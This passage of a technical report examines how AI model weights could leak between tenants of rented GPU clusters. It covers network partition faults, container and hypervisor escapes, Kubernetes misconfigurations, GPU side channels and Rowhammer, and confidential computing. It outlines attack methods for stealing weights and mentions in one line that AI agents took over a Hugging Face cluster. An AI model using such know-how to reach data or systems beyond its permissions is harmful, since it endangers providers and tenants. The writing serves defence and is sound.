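Both InfiniBand faults that Nanos and colleagues describe involved the default partition. On one cluster, the provider had created a new partition for the testers but left the default key FFFF active and configured the SA_Key wrongly. The top bit of FFFF is 1, so the testers had full membership when it should have been limited. They stopped after a standard query to the subnet administrator returned 532 machine names and endpoints, including some that belonged to other customers and to internal partitions.

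They told the provider to delete the default key and change the SA_Key. NVIDIA's guidelines and Oracle's practice suggest a less drastic fix: keep the default partition for the subnet manager and make tenants' servers limited members of it. Limited members can still query the subnet administrator, so the provider must also restrict the information they can get from it.

On the other cluster, the provider had correctly placed the testers' four servers in an isolated partition, but the servers were also full members of the default partition, which contained every machine on the network. The provider had also not set an M_Key. The four servers could not reach one another in a simple InfiniBand test, yet discovery tools running on them found 80 nodes. The provider said it had not finished preparing the cluster and had left out the M_Key because it was rushing to hand over the machines.

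Nanos and colleagues blame the partition settings for the odd result, but the missing M_Key probably contributed. Discovery tools typically send the same type of packet as the subnet manager, and P_Keys do not block those packets, so the 80 nodes might have stayed visible even with correct partitions. A tenant whose servers cannot reach one another should check what else those servers can find before assuming that isolation is too strict.

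Neither fault gave the testers access to weights. They saw the names of other machines and how the network connected them, which could help a thief choose a target. To copy B's weights over the backend, A would still have to get a packet to B's network card, forge or obtain a connection, and supply a valid memory key and address. If B's servers are also in the default partition, A's full membership in it lets A's packets reach their network cards. The main remaining obstacles would then be the connection numbers and memory keys, which *ReDMArk* and *NeVerMore* found to be weak protection. SemiAnalysis did not try this, and Taranov and colleagues ran their InfiniBand tests on their own cluster, so the full attack remains unproven on a rented cluster.

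In August 2025 SemiAnalysis sent the providers it worked with a list of criteria for such checks, later published in *ClusterMAX™ 2.0* (Nanos, Nishball and Shen, 2025). One criterion was whether the backend separates tenants with P_Keys or VLANs. In a test it completed that November, SemiAnalysis could still see other endpoints on one provider's network. The provider's marketing team later asked it twice to remove or reword the finding, but effectively confirmed the fault by saying that engineers had corrected the keys by the end of the year.

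### Ethernet backends

Clusters that run RDMA over Ethernet can use VLANs, VXLAN and EVPN on the backend as well. Juniper's *EVPN/VXLAN GPU Backend Fabric*, a design guide from a network equipment maker, gives each tenant a separate routing table on the switches that servers plug into. In this design, each of a server's eight GPUs connects to a different switch. B's two servers therefore use sixteen ports on eight switches, and the provider has to assign all sixteen ports to B. If it assigns one to A by mistake, the GPU behind that port may lose contact with B's other GPUs over the backend, and A gains a path to that GPU's network card.

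Separating tenants is harder for a provider that rents out individual GPUs, because ports on the same server then belong to different tenants. Juniper's guide *EVPN/VXLAN GPU Backend Fabric for Multitenancy* therefore calls for separation inside the server as well as across the network.

Oracle's Ethernet clusters also require a server to authenticate before it can use the backend. The server does this under 802.1X, a standard for admitting devices to a network, and the switch then configures the port for the right tenant. The systems that control admission are outside the backend. InfiniBand has no such step, and its subnet manager has to communicate with tenants' cards over the same network that carries their data.

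Ethernet is therefore easier to secure against tenants with administrator rights, and it can use IPsec between servers. But Ethernet clusters are not necessarily better isolated in practice. Both published cases of wrong keys involve InfiniBand, but SemiAnalysis found undivided frontends, which shows that providers also neglect the more familiar VLAN and VXLAN.

### NVLink across a rack

NVLink, NVIDIA's direct connection between GPUs, used to connect only GPUs in the same server. In newer systems it connects the GPUs across a whole rack, and they can read and write one another's memory over it. The switches of the backend network do not carry this traffic, so neither P_Keys nor VLANs restrict it.

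The GB200 NVL72 has 72 GPUs in 18 trays, with about 186 GB of memory per GPU. B's model would fit in two trays, and the provider might rent the other sixteen to someone else. NVIDIA's *High-Speed Fabric Management* explains that all 72 GPUs belong to one NVLink partition by default and can communicate. The guide describes this default as suitable for most cases unless workloads have strong security requirements. Workloads from two tenants in one rack have such requirements, so the provider must create a partition for each tenant before either loads a model.

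NVIDIA's *NVLink Partition Management* describes the partitions as hardware isolation domains, which means that trays in different partitions cannot open NVLink connections to each other. It calls them only "one piece of the puzzle", because two trays with no NVLink path between them can still share a frontend or backend network. A partition also cannot extend beyond its NVLink system. If B's model grew beyond one rack, the traffic between racks would cross the backend, and its isolation would again depend on P_Keys or virtual networks.

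Tenants who share a single server need to be separated in a similar way. Armada, which sells software for this purpose, compares three NVLink settings. Turning NVLink off isolates the GPUs well but forces their traffic onto slower connections. Leaving it on without partitions gives no isolation. Adding partitions keeps the speed and blocks traffic between tenants, if the software has programmed the NVLink switches correctly.

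Every tenant's jobs run at full speed even if the rack's NVLink network has not been partitioned, so the fault does not show up in normal use. To find it, the provider has to try to open an NVLink connection between trays that should be in different partitions and confirm that the attempt fails.

When a server moves from one tenant to another, the provider has to update its virtual networks, storage permissions, P_Keys and any NVLink partition together. Oracle automates this for InfiniBand with control software that adds a server's cards to the tenant's partition at the start of the rental and removes them at the end. The software also regularly compares its records with the subnet manager's. Without that comparison, a server might still belong to the previous tenant's partition without either tenant noticing.

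## Separating workloads that share servers and management software

Dividing the networks does little to protect tenant B's weights if tenant A's program runs on the same server, because A can look for them without sending a packet. A may not even need to share a server with B if the cluster's management software lets A start a program with B's permissions.

### One kernel for every container

The kernel is the core of an operating system. Other programs request files, memory and devices from it through a few hundred system calls. A container has no kernel of its own, so its programs run on the server's kernel, which restricts what they can access and use. On Linux, namespaces hide other containers' processes, files and network connections, control groups cap the processor time and memory each container can use, and filters block some system calls.

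The same kernel enforces these limits for A and B. If A exploits a flaw in a system call that the filters still allow, A may gain control of the kernel and escape all the limits. The Hacker News (2026) reports that in May 2026 a researcher named Kim disclosed Dirty Frag, a chain of two kernel flaws that reliably gave an ordinary user administrator rights on most major Linux distributions. A tightly restricted container may lack the access needed to exploit a particular flaw, but the operator has to get the restrictions right for every container on the server.

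### The privileged helper in GPU containers

A container starts from an image, a package of files that the tenant supplies. To use a GPU, it also needs access to the device and driver libraries that match the server's driver. NVIDIA's Container Toolkit adds both as the container starts. Adding them requires administrator rights on the server, so the toolkit uses hooks, small programs that run outside the container with those rights. Starting a GPU container therefore involves additional privileged code, beyond what starts any container, and this code works on files that the tenant chose.

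*NVIDIAScape*, a July 2025 report by the cloud security company Wiz, describes a flaw in one of these hooks (CVE-2025-23266, severity 9.0 out of 10). The hook took some of its settings from the tenant's image, so a malicious image could make it run the tenant's code with administrator rights on the server. That code ran before the container started, so restrictions on the container did not confine it.

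Wiz reported the flaw to NVIDIA on 17 May 2025, and NVIDIA announced the fix on 15 July. Version 1.17.8 of the toolkit fixed the flaw by keeping container-controlled settings from reaching the hook. Operators who could not update immediately could disable the hook. Keeping a server off the internet does not protect it, because the attack arrives inside a container image. Wiz therefore advises operators to start by updating the servers that run images from outsiders.

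*Breaking Out Of The AI Cage* (Ben-Sasson and Riancho, 2025) describes an earlier escape through the same toolkit. Version 1.17.8 is no longer recent enough because of a later flaw, which may also let an attacker run code and gain extra privileges (Red Hat, *CVE-2026-24260*). NVIDIA gives this flaw a score of 8.5 in its own record, reproduced in Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026).

| Flaw | Error | Fixed in | Made public |
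|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-0132 | The toolkit checked a file path that could change before the toolkit used it | 1.16.2 | 2024 |
| CVE-2025-23266 | A privileged hook trusted settings from the tenant's image | 1.17.8 | July 2025 |
| CVE-2026-24260 | A gap between a check and its use, as in 2024 | 1.19.1 | July 2026 |

Many providers are further behind than that. Nanos and colleagues began their tests for SemiAnalysis nine months after the 2025 flaw was fixed, and they still found it. Their program used this flaw in the container escapes mentioned earlier, but it got only as far as the surrounding VM.

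Only a few of the providers that Nanos and colleagues tested had an automated way to follow security bulletins, and most of the others updated on a fixed cycle of a month or longer. One unnamed provider failed all four version checks, which covered NVIDIA's CUDA software, two programs that run containers, and the firmware of the network cards. The researchers advise providers to join NVIDIA's early-notice programme, whose members learn about flaws before the public does.

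### What a virtual machine adds

A VM has its own kernel, so tenant A's system calls go to a kernel that tenant B does not use. When A's programs use memory, the processor translates each address through a table that only the hypervisor can change, so A cannot address B's memory even if it fully controls its own kernel. When the provider assigns a whole GPU to a VM, the GPU driver also runs inside that VM, so a flaw in the driver gives A control only of a VM it already administers.

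To reach B, A has to find a flaw in the hypervisor or in the programs that imitate disks, network cards and other devices for the VM. A can send these fewer kinds of request than it could send a full kernel, so there are fewer places for a flaw.

Ben-Sasson and Riancho of Wiz conclude that containers should not be the only barrier between tenants. Besides VMs, they recommend hardened container software such as gVisor, which handles most system calls itself instead of passing them to the server's kernel. gVisor provides less protection when tenants run GPU programs, because it still has to pass many of those programs' requests to the server's GPU driver.

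### How the IOMMU confines a GPU

A GPU reads and writes the server's main memory directly, much as an RDMA network card does, and the processor's tables do not check those accesses. When the provider assigns a GPU to A's VM, A's driver supplies the addresses the GPU uses. Without another check, A could have the GPU copy any memory in the server, including B's weights on their way to B's GPUs.

The input-output memory management unit (IOMMU) provides that check. It is a circuit between the devices and main memory, and the hypervisor gives it a table for the devices of each VM. As a simplified example, suppose A's VM has 500 GB of memory, which the hypervisor has placed in one block that starts at physical address 1,000 GB:

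1. A's driver tells the GPU to read from address 20 GB, as the VM numbers its memory.
2. The GPU sends a request with that address.
3. The IOMMU looks up the address in A's table and sends the request to physical address 1,020 GB.
4. If the driver asks for address 700 GB instead, the table has no entry and the IOMMU refuses the request.

The IOMMU can only check requests that pass through it. GPUs and network cards often connect to the processor through a PCI Express switch. Two devices on the same switch can exchange data directly unless a setting called Access Control Services (ACS) sends their requests through the IOMMU. Operators often turn ACS off on single-tenant servers because the detour slows transfers between GPUs and network cards. A provider that later divides such a server into VMs has to turn ACS back on. NVLink traffic also bypasses the IOMMU, so NVLink has to be partitioned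 separately.

### What a hypervisor flaw would undo

The hypervisor controls both the memory tables and the IOMMU's tables, so an attacker who takes it over can read the memory of every VM on the server, assign B's GPUs to another VM, and copy B's weights as B's software loads them. Running B's software in containers inside its VM would not prevent this.

A flaw that may allow such a takeover became public in July 2026. Januscape, or CVE-2026-53359, is an error in KVM, the hypervisor built into the Linux kernel. It had been there for 16 years. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-53359*, an administrator of a VM could make KVM use memory it had already released, which could crash the server or potentially run the attacker's code on it. The University of Michigan's *Januscape Linux flaw*, a warning to its IT staff, says a successful attacker could take over every VM on the server.

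The attacker needs administrator rights inside a VM, which tenants normally have. The provider must also have enabled nested virtualization, which lets a tenant run VMs inside its own.

It is less certain that the flaw allows a full takeover in practice. Ubuntu's *Januscape Linux vulnerability mitigations available* notes that the published demonstration only crashes the server, though some reports claim that a complete exploit exists. Kim claims that a takeover is possible but has not released the program behind the claim. If it were published, attackers of class OC2 could use it to take over a server.

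Januscape also matters when the provider runs A's container inside a VM that A does not administer. The toolkit flaw would give A administrator rights in that VM, which are one of Januscape's two requirements. A provider that still ran a vulnerable toolkit in the spring of 2026 may be just as slow to update its hypervisor. Slow patching could then open both the container and VM boundaries, even though the two flaws are unrelated.

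A tenant cannot fix this flaw because the patch must be applied to the physical server's kernel. The provider usually has to restart the server to install it, which interrupts customers because a VM with its own GPU can rarely move to another server while running. Red Hat's interim measure is to turn off nested virtualization. Most GPU customers would not miss this feature, but tenants that use small VMs to contain untrusted programs need it.

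Researchers disclosed several other flaws of this kind in 2026:

- In June, Kim published ITScape, which The Hacker News calls the first public demonstration of an escape from a KVM virtual machine on Arm processors. NVIDIA's GB200 racks use Arm processors.
- GajShield's *New Zapscape KVM flaw could let privileged L1 guest code escape*, a post by a security vendor, describes another KVM flaw that only an update to the physical server's kernel can fix.
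- OSV's *CVE-2026-27211* (2026) records a flaw in Cloud Hypervisor, a program that runs VMs. It trusted data that a VM had written to its own disk, and could as a result reveal files on the server.

In both the Cloud Hypervisor error and the one in NVIDIA's toolkit, a program on the server relied on information that the tenant controlled. Moving from containers to VMs reduces the number of such programs but does not eliminate them.

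### Namespaces, admission rules and node agents

Giving B whole servers protects it from its neighbours' containers and VMs, but not from a control plane that accepts commands from A. Kubernetes, the most common control plane for containers, joins many servers, called nodes, into one cluster. A user asks its API server to start a pod, a small group of containers. The scheduler chooses a node, and the kubelet, an agent on that node, starts the containers.

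Providers often give each tenant a Kubernetes namespace, which is unrelated to the Linux namespaces that hide processes. It groups a tenant's pods, passwords and permissions so that one tenant's account cannot list or change another's. It does not divide up the servers, so pods from different namespaces can run on the same node and share its kernel. Some Kubernetes records, including those that describe the nodes, belong to no namespace.

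Admission rules check each request before the cluster acts on it. They should refuse any pod that asks for administrator rights on its node or access to the node's files. Without these rules, anyone allowed to start a pod can take over a node without exploiting a flaw. Nanos and colleagues note that Hugging Face had no such rules on a cluster that AI agents took over in July 2026.

The kubelet can run commands in every container on its node and handles the passwords those containers use. It should accept requests only from the control plane, after checking a cryptographic credential. The node's credentials need protection too, because a program that escapes its container can usually read them.

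Ben-Sasson and Riancho used the 2024 toolkit flaw to escape a container at DigitalOcean, a cloud provider, and found Kubernetes credentials of this kind on the node. The credentials let them list more than 700 nodes and retrieve a stored secret. That secret belonged to their own test container, but they say the credentials also gave access to other customers' secrets, source code and models. Giving B its own nodes in that cluster would not have protected its secrets, because the attacker could have used the stolen credentials from any other node.

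A provider can limit the damage from a compromised node by restricting each node's credentials to the pods that run there. Giving each tenant its own control plane is a stronger measure, because a tenant's requests then go to an API server that has no record of other tenants' pods or passwords. The tenants also need separate nodes, but vCluster's software, for example, lets the provider decide whether to separate them. The company recommends private nodes, which serve only one tenant, for tenants that do not trust one another.

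### The cluster that let one tenant run programs as another

The provider in SemiAnalysis's worst case had chosen shared nodes. Nanos and colleagues could see the names of other tenants' namespaces, the labels on the nodes and the resources of the physical servers, which suggested that several tenants were using the same machines. They looked further and found the unenforced default-deny rule and the publicly reachable kubelets described earlier, as well as software more than two years out of date. The outdated software included NVIDIA's GPU Operator, which installs the Container Toolkit and other GPU software on each node.

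Together these faults gave the testers three possible ways to obtain another tenant's credentials and run programs in its environment, and they demonstrated one of them. No single fault looks as serious as the result. An exposed kubelet is less dangerous if all the pods on its node belong to one tenant, and old software is less dangerous if outsiders cannot reach it.

One of the real tenants on those nodes was a well-known company that served open models. Its weights were presumably already public, but an attacker could have read its customers' prompts and changed the answers. Nanos and colleagues point out that some customers' coding agents would run any command in an altered answer, so the attack could have spread to the customers' machines. If a company had served a private model from the same nodes, an attacker could have stolen its weights.

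The repair took several months and repeated reminders. It mainly consisted of upgrading vCluster's software and following the maker's recommendations.

### The dashboard that could read every tenant's logs

At another provider, the weak point was a monitoring service. The testers' dashboard showed their own four servers and, by mistake, one that belonged to someone else. The testers told the provider, which corrected the display.

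They then found that the correction had changed only what the dashboard showed. The dashboard fetched its data with a key that could read every tenant's logs and measurements. When the testers queried the database directly with that key, they received every other tenant's records, including those of the national intelligence agency. Nanos and colleagues report that the provider that exposed the agency's data patched the fault within a week, and that they checked the repair.

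The records included how busy each GPU was, how full each directory was, the names of projects and pods, and measurements from the firewall and switches. A thief could use them to find which servers run a large model and where its files are, even though the records did not contain weights. Logs also often contain passwords that a program has printed by mistake.

The database itself should check which tenant is making a request, using a separate key for each tenant that gives access only to that tenant's records. The provider's staff can use a different system for internal logs. Even if a tenant sees only its own data on the screen, the key used to fetch it may also give access to other tenants' records.

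### Wiz's 2024 findings at hosted model services

Similar faults had appeared two years earlier at companies that run customers' models for them. Customers upload a model, and the service uses it to answer requests on shared servers. The upload is often a program as well as data. Python's pickle, a common file format for models, can contain instructions that run as soon as someone loads the file. Other services accept whole containers, which are designed to run code.

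Wiz tested this at Hugging Face, the largest public library of AI models, in research it published in April 2024. Its researchers added their own code to a copy of GPT-2, an old public model, and uploaded it as a private model. When they asked the model a question, Hugging Face's servers ran the code in a pod on a shared Kubernetes cluster. From the pod, the researchers reached an Amazon service that gives each server its identity, and used it to obtain the node's role in the cluster and read secrets stored there. Wiz concluded that an attacker could have gone on to reach other customers' private models.

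A second weakness affected the Hugging Face service that hosts customers' applications. Applications were well confined while they ran, but Hugging Face built them in a less restricted environment that could read and overwrite every image in a store shared by many customers. An attacker could have replaced another customer's application with an altered copy.

Hugging Face says it has resolved all the issues related to the exploit and further segmented the areas where models run. It still allows pickle files because many of its users depend on them, but it scans them, marks dangerous ones, and promotes Safetensors, a format that stores model weights without executable code. Wiz also recommended a setting that stops pods from accessing the node's identity. Hugging Face has become a Wiz customer, so neither company is a neutral judge of the fix.

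Wiz's *The risk in malicious AI models* describes a different fault at Replicate, another hosting service. Wiz researchers uploaded a container and found that it shared network connections with a trusted helper program, which had an open, unencrypted connection to a queue of many customers' requests. They had no password for the queue, but they could insert commands into the helper's connection. In a test between two of their own accounts, they intercepted a prompt and its answer and showed that they could alter the answer.

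Wiz says an attacker could have used the queue to send questions to customers' private models. This would have let an outsider use those models, but it would not have directly copied their weights.

Replicate's account, *Shared network vulnerability disclosure* by nickstenning, philandstuff and zeke (2024), explains that the company had known it needed to encrypt the traffic but thought the containers' isolation gave it time to do so. On 2 February 2024 Replicate removed the network privileges that the attack required, and by 20 February it had encrypted all internal traffic from customers' models. It found no evidence that anyone had exploited the fault.

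These repairs closed the route that Wiz had used, but customers still shared the queue. When Ben-Sasson and Riancho later tried the 2024 toolkit flaw on Replicate, they escaped from their container and found a password on the node that let them reach the same queue despite the encryption.

The third report, Wiz's *SAPwned*, is about SAP AI Core, a service on which companies train and run models. SAP's admission rules blocked the dangerous settings the researchers tried first, such as running as an administrator, but allowed two others. One let a customer's program see the processes of the proxy that filtered the program's traffic. The other let the program run under the proxy's user ID, which was exempt from the filter.

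Once past the filter, the researchers found several internal services that required no password. Six shared file systems held code and training data sorted by customer, and a logging service exposed the keys to its cloud storage. An installation service let them start a pod with full control of the Kubernetes cluster. With that control, they could read customers' passwords for other cloud services, and an attacker could have stolen or altered private models.

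Wiz reported the flaws on 25 January 2024, and SAP made a first repair on 16 February. Twelve days later, Wiz bypassed that repair using two new flaws. SAP had fixed all the flaws by 15 May, and Wiz says nobody compromised customer data. Wiz mainly advised protecting the internal services as well, because the filter had been almost the only obstacle.

Google's model hosting service, Vertex AI, has had a related problem. *Pickle in the Middle*, a report by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a flaw in the software customers use to upload models. The software gave the storage folder a predictable name and did not check who owned the folder, so an outsider could replace a customer's model during the upload and run code where the customer's models ran. Google has fixed the flaw. Safetensors would have kept code out of the model file, but it does not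 protect a service that accepts whole containers.

Isolation between tenants also does not protect a company from a harmful model that it installs itself. In Unit 42's *ModeLeak*, a poisoned model from a public library could copy the other models in the same customer's Vertex AI environment. B should therefore run outside models in a separate VM, under an account without permission to open B's own weight files.

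## Sharing a GPU, and encrypting what it holds

Tenant B's 1 TB model fills its GPUs, so B has no reason to share them. But suppose B also runs a private 20 GB model, which needs only a quarter of an 80 GB GPU. For less than the price of a whole GPU, the provider may offer B a share of one that tenant A also uses. Containers or VMs still separate the tenants' software on the server, but separation inside the GPU depends on how the provider shares it.

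### Time-slicing, MPS and MIG

With time-slicing, programs take turns on the whole GPU. Multi-Process Service (MPS) lets several programs use the GPU's processors at the same time. Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) divides the hardware into up to seven partitions, each with its own processors and a fixed part of the memory.

In all three modes, each program has its own page tables, which translate the addresses it uses into physical locations in GPU memory. A's program therefore normally has no address that leads to B's weights. The modes differ in what else the two tenants share:

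| Part of the GPU | Time-slicing | MPS | MIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Separate page tables, no fixed division | Separate page tables, no fixed division | Separate page tables, plus a fixed part of memory with its own controllers |
| L2 cache, which holds recently used data | Shared in turn | Shared at the same time | Separate sections |
| Translation lookaside buffers (TLBs), which hold recent address translations | Shared | Shared | The last and largest level is shared |
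| Links to the server and other GPUs | Shared | Shared | PCI Express is shared; direct transfers to other GPUs are normally off |

Of the ways to share a GPU, MIG separates workloads the most. According to the survey *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024), each partition has its own path to memory, including cache sections, memory controllers and address lines. The partitions still share a TLB, and *Improving Multi-Instance GPU Efficiency via Sub-Entry Sharing TLB Design* (2024) reports that this makes programs in different partitions slow each other down. *An Online Fragmentation-Aware Scheduler for Managing GPU-Sharing Workloads on Multi-Instance GPUs* (2025) notes that they also compete for PCI Express bandwidth.

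Red Hat points out that MIG tenants share a driver, so a flaw in it could affect them all. NVIDIA's vGPU software can give each tenant's VM its own driver, but it does not work on servers with Arm processors.

Time-slicing cannot guarantee full isolation, so Red Hat recommends it mainly for development and short bursts of work. Time-slicing and MPS are reasonable when one tenant wants to use its own GPU more fully. Tenants who do not trust each other need at least MIG.

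### Data left in memory

Each of a GPU's processors has a small, fast memory called local memory. *LeftoverLocals* (Sorensen and Khlaaf, 2024) showed that some GPUs did not clear this memory between programs, so the next program could read what the last one had left there. The flaw, CVE-2023-4969, affected GPUs from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination. NVIDIA told the researchers that its GPUs were not affected.

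On an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, the attack recovered about 5.5 megabytes (MB) each time the GPU ran a program, or about 181 MB for one question to a small language model. That was enough for the researchers to reconstruct the model's answer. They did not reconstruct a private model's weights, but an attacker might collect fragments of them over time, because a GPU also copies pieces of the weights into local memory while it multiplies them.

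AMD's fix is an operating mode that keeps different users' programs from running at the same time and clears local memory between them. An administrator has to turn it on, so a tenant sharing an AMD GPU should ask whether the provider has done so.

### Activity inferred through caches and counters

Even if tenant A cannot read tenant B's data, A may notice B's effect on a part they share, which is called a side channel. For example, if B's program pushes A's data out of a cache, A's next read of that data takes longer. A covert channel uses the same effect on purpose. A program that already has the data sends it by slowing the shared part down or leaving it alone, and an accomplice measures the delays.

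Zhang and colleagues built a covert channel between MIG partitions through the shared TLB, according to *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems*. *PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) later reported two more covert channels on NVIDIA's GH200, which combines an Arm processor and a GPU in one module. A hardware counter tracks how often the GPU reads each region of the server's main memory, and after 256 reads the driver moves the data into GPU memory, where access is faster.

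All MIG partitions share a limited pool of counters. In the researchers' tests, a program that read about 360 to 380 regions used up the pool and erased the counts of a program in another partition. To detect this, a spy reads one of its own regions 254 times, waits, then reads it twice more. If the data does not move, another program has probably erased the count. The spy can also time how long the driver takes to move its data, which is longer when the driver is busy with other tenants.

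Nazaraliyev and colleagues used the counters to send about 8,500 bits per second between partitions, with a 1.5% error rate. By measuring the driver's delays, they could usually tell which language model another tenant was running, and they estimated the length of a prompt to within about five tokens on average. They did not recover weights or the text of prompts. At 8,500 bits per second, even B's 20 GB model would take seven months to send, and only a program inside B's partition that could already read the model could send it.

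NVIDIA told the researchers that it does not consider the leak a security issue. It described the leak as coarse and said that tenants who distrust each other do not share NVLink. The researchers reply that the attack does not need shared NVLink. NVIDIA is right that the leak poses little direct danger to weights, but a tenant who wants to keep its activity secret should not rely on MIG. Renting a whole GH200 server removes both channels, since no other tenant uses the server's counters or driver.

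### Activity inferred over NVLink

Tenants with separate GPUs may still leak information to each other if NVLink connects those GPUs. *Spy in the GPU-box* (Dutta, Naghibijouybari and colleagues, 2023) tested this on an NVIDIA DGX-1, a server with eight older P100 GPUs. A program on one GPU read memory on a second GPU over NVLink, which filled part of the second GPU's L2 cache. By timing later reads, the program could identify the application running on the second GPU and infer the size of a neural network layer.

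As a covert channel, this method carried about 4 MB per second. At that rate, sending the 20 GB model would take less than an hour and a half, and the 1 TB model about three days. The attacker would still need a program on B's GPU that could read the weights, but that program could then send them to A without crossing the network that B's firewall monitors.

The attack may be harder on newer hardware. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* notes that the H100 has a larger L2 cache and that its confidential mode may keep an attacker from reaching another GPU's memory. NVLink partitions also block that access if the provider sets them up correctly.

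Blocking access to memory may not hide traffic. In *NVBleed*, Zhang, Nazaraliyev and colleagues (2025) identified applications by measuring congestion on NVLink, in one case across two VMs on Google's cloud. Their covert channel carried about 70,000 bits per second, so sending the 20 GB model through it would take almost four weeks. A provider can avoid the problem by never connecting two tenants' GPUs to the same NVLink switches, which for racks such as the GB200 NVL72 means renting the whole rack to one tenant.

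### Flipping bits in GPU memory

The page tables sit in GPU memory, where an attacker may be able to change them without permission. Memory stores each bit as a small electric charge in cells arranged in rows. If a program reads one row many times in quick succession, charge leaks from neighbouring rows and some of their bits flip. This is called Rowhammer, and researchers have known about it in ordinary computer memory for more than a decade.

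*GPUHammer* (Lin et al., 2025) first demonstrated Rowhammer, an attack that flips bits in memory, on a discrete NVIDIA graphics card, the RTX A6000. One flipped bit in a model's weights cut the model's accuracy from 80% to 1%, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia warns users some GPUs could be at risk of damaging cyberattack*. The attack corrupted results but did not reveal the weights.

Three attacks in 2026 went further by flipping bits in page tables. The flips make an entry in the attacker's own page table point to another page table, which the attacker can then edit to reach any location in GPU memory.

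Hu, Brown and colleagues, in *GDDRHammer*, tested 25 NVIDIA cards and found that nearly all the A6000s were vulnerable. From an ordinary user's GPU program, they gained access to all the memory of the GPU and the server. Another team's attack, GeForge, achieved a similar takeover, and Tom's Hardware reports that it flipped 1,171 bits on a consumer RTX 3060. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) explains that these takeovers work only if the IOMMU, which limits what the GPU can reach in main memory, is off.

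The third attack is the most relevant to weight theft. In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) read the GPU memory of other users' programs on a time-sliced A6000 and report extracting cryptographic keys and a language model's weights. They also took over the server, with the IOMMU on, by corrupting data that the GPU driver trusted. Google paid them a $600 reward, and NVIDIA said it might update its security notice.

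All these attacks assumed that error-correcting code (ECC) was off. ECC stores extra check bits with the data that let the GPU correct one flipped bit in a small block and detect two. NVIDIA's main advice after GPUHammer was to turn ECC on. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) then showed a way to flip far more bits, including two or three in the same block.

| Attack | Bit flips per GB on an A6000, ECC off | Works with ECC on? | Works with IOMMU on? | Most serious result |
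|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 | No | Does not need main memory | Corrupted model |
| GeForge | 18 | No | No | Control of the server |
| GPUBreach | 45 | No | Yes | Other users' weights read; control of the server |
| GDDRHammer | 758 | No | No | Control of the server |
| GPUThor | 114,488 | Yes | Yes, with one rare error | Control of the server |

The counts come from *GPUThor*, which uses each earlier paper's reported results. It lists 94.8 flips per section of memory for GDDRHammer, but Hu and colleagues report 129 in their version.

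With ECC on, GPUThor caused about one error an hour that the A6000 could detect but not correct. Each one stopped every program on the GPU until someone reset it. Twenty-six such errors let the researchers take over the server in the 10 milliseconds before the GPU stopped, but only with the IOMMU off. One triple error passed through ECC unnoticed and allowed a takeover with the IOMMU on.

These takeovers started from an ordinary user's program on a machine with no other tenants, where the attacker could predict the layout of GPU memory. Another tenant's activity might make this harder. An attacker who gained control of the server could read any weights on it that confidential computing did not protect.

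The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports takeovers of four card models with ECC on, but the GPUThor paper demonstrates this only on the A6000. The other three were in cloud machines where the provider gave no option to turn ECC on. Lin and colleagues had also found two cloud providers that rented out A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC off by default, so a tenant cannot assume that even this basic protection is on. One reason to leave it off is that ECC takes up about 6% of the memory on these cards and can slow programs by up to 10%.

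NVIDIA published a new notice on 21 August 2026. According to a summary by OSG (2026), a computing network for researchers, the notice recommends using ECC and the IOMMU together, choosing data centre GPUs for sensitive work, and watching for memory errors and unexpected resets. A driver update alone cannot fully fix the fault. In *GPUThor*, Lin and colleagues call for stronger error correction and better protection in the memory chips, which would require new hardware. According to The Next Web, they plan to release their code on 15 November.

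B's 80 GB GPUs use HBM, a different kind of memory, in which the researchers found no bit flips. TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* adds that Hopper and Blackwell cards with error correction inside the memory chips turn it on automatically. HBM is therefore the safer choice for now. However, GPUThor's patterns were developed for GDDR6, the memory in workstation cards, and someone may find patterns that work on HBM.

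### How GPU confidential computing works

Giving B whole GPUs protects it from A's side channels and bit flips, but not from the provider's administrators. Confidential computing is meant to protect B from them too. It relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-protected area that other software on the machine cannot read. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP can run a whole VM inside a TEE, and such a VM is called a confidential VM. The processor encrypts the VM's memory and prevents the hypervisor from reading it. NVIDIA introduced a matching mode for GPUs with the H100.

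Suppose B rents servers from a provider it does not trust. B encrypts the weights on its own premises and uploads only the encrypted files. It keeps the key in a key service it runs elsewhere.

1. **Start.** The provider starts B's confidential VM and assigns it GPUs in confidential mode. The processor measures the VM's starting software, which means it computes a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software. Each GPU checks that NVIDIA signed its firmware and measures it too.
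2. **Attestation.** B's key service sends the VM a random number. The processor and each GPU return a report that contains this number and their measurements, signed with a key held inside the chip. The random number prevents the provider from reusing an old report.
3. **Verification.** The key service checks that the signatures come from genuine chips, that the measurements match the software B built, that the firmware is recent and that no debugging mode is on.
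4. **Release of the key.** If every check passes, the service encrypts the weight key so that only the VM in the report can open it, and sends it.
5. **Encrypted transfer.** The VM decrypts the weights in its protected memory. It then encrypts them again with a temporary key that it has agreed with the GPU and places them in ordinary memory, where the GPU can fetch them.
6. **Protected GPU memory.** The GPU decrypts the weights and stores them in a region that it does not let the rest of the server read.

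If an administrator adds a weight-copying program to the VM, the measurement changes and B's service withholds the key. If the administrator copies ordinary memory while the model loads, the copy contains only encrypted data. Once the weights are in the GPU, the server's own software cannot read them either. The provider can still switch the servers off, delete the files, and see when data moves and how much.

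The H100 does not encrypt its GPU memory. It protects the memory by blocking access from the server and by housing it in the same sealed package as the processor, which makes it hard to attach a probe.

This protection depends on how strict the checks in step 3 are. If B's key service accepted outdated firmware, for example, the provider could start a GPU on firmware with a known flaw and still receive the key. B also should not let the provider run the key service, because the provider could then release the key to itself.

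### What it costs in speed

Calculations inside the GPU run at nearly full speed because the data there is not encrypted. The main slowdown comes from moving data between the processor and the GPU. In a 2023 post, *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA H100 GPUs for Secure and Trustworthy AI*, NVIDIA put the limit on these transfers at roughly 4 GB per second, because the processor has to encrypt everything it sends. An ordinary connection to an H100 carries more than ten times as much.

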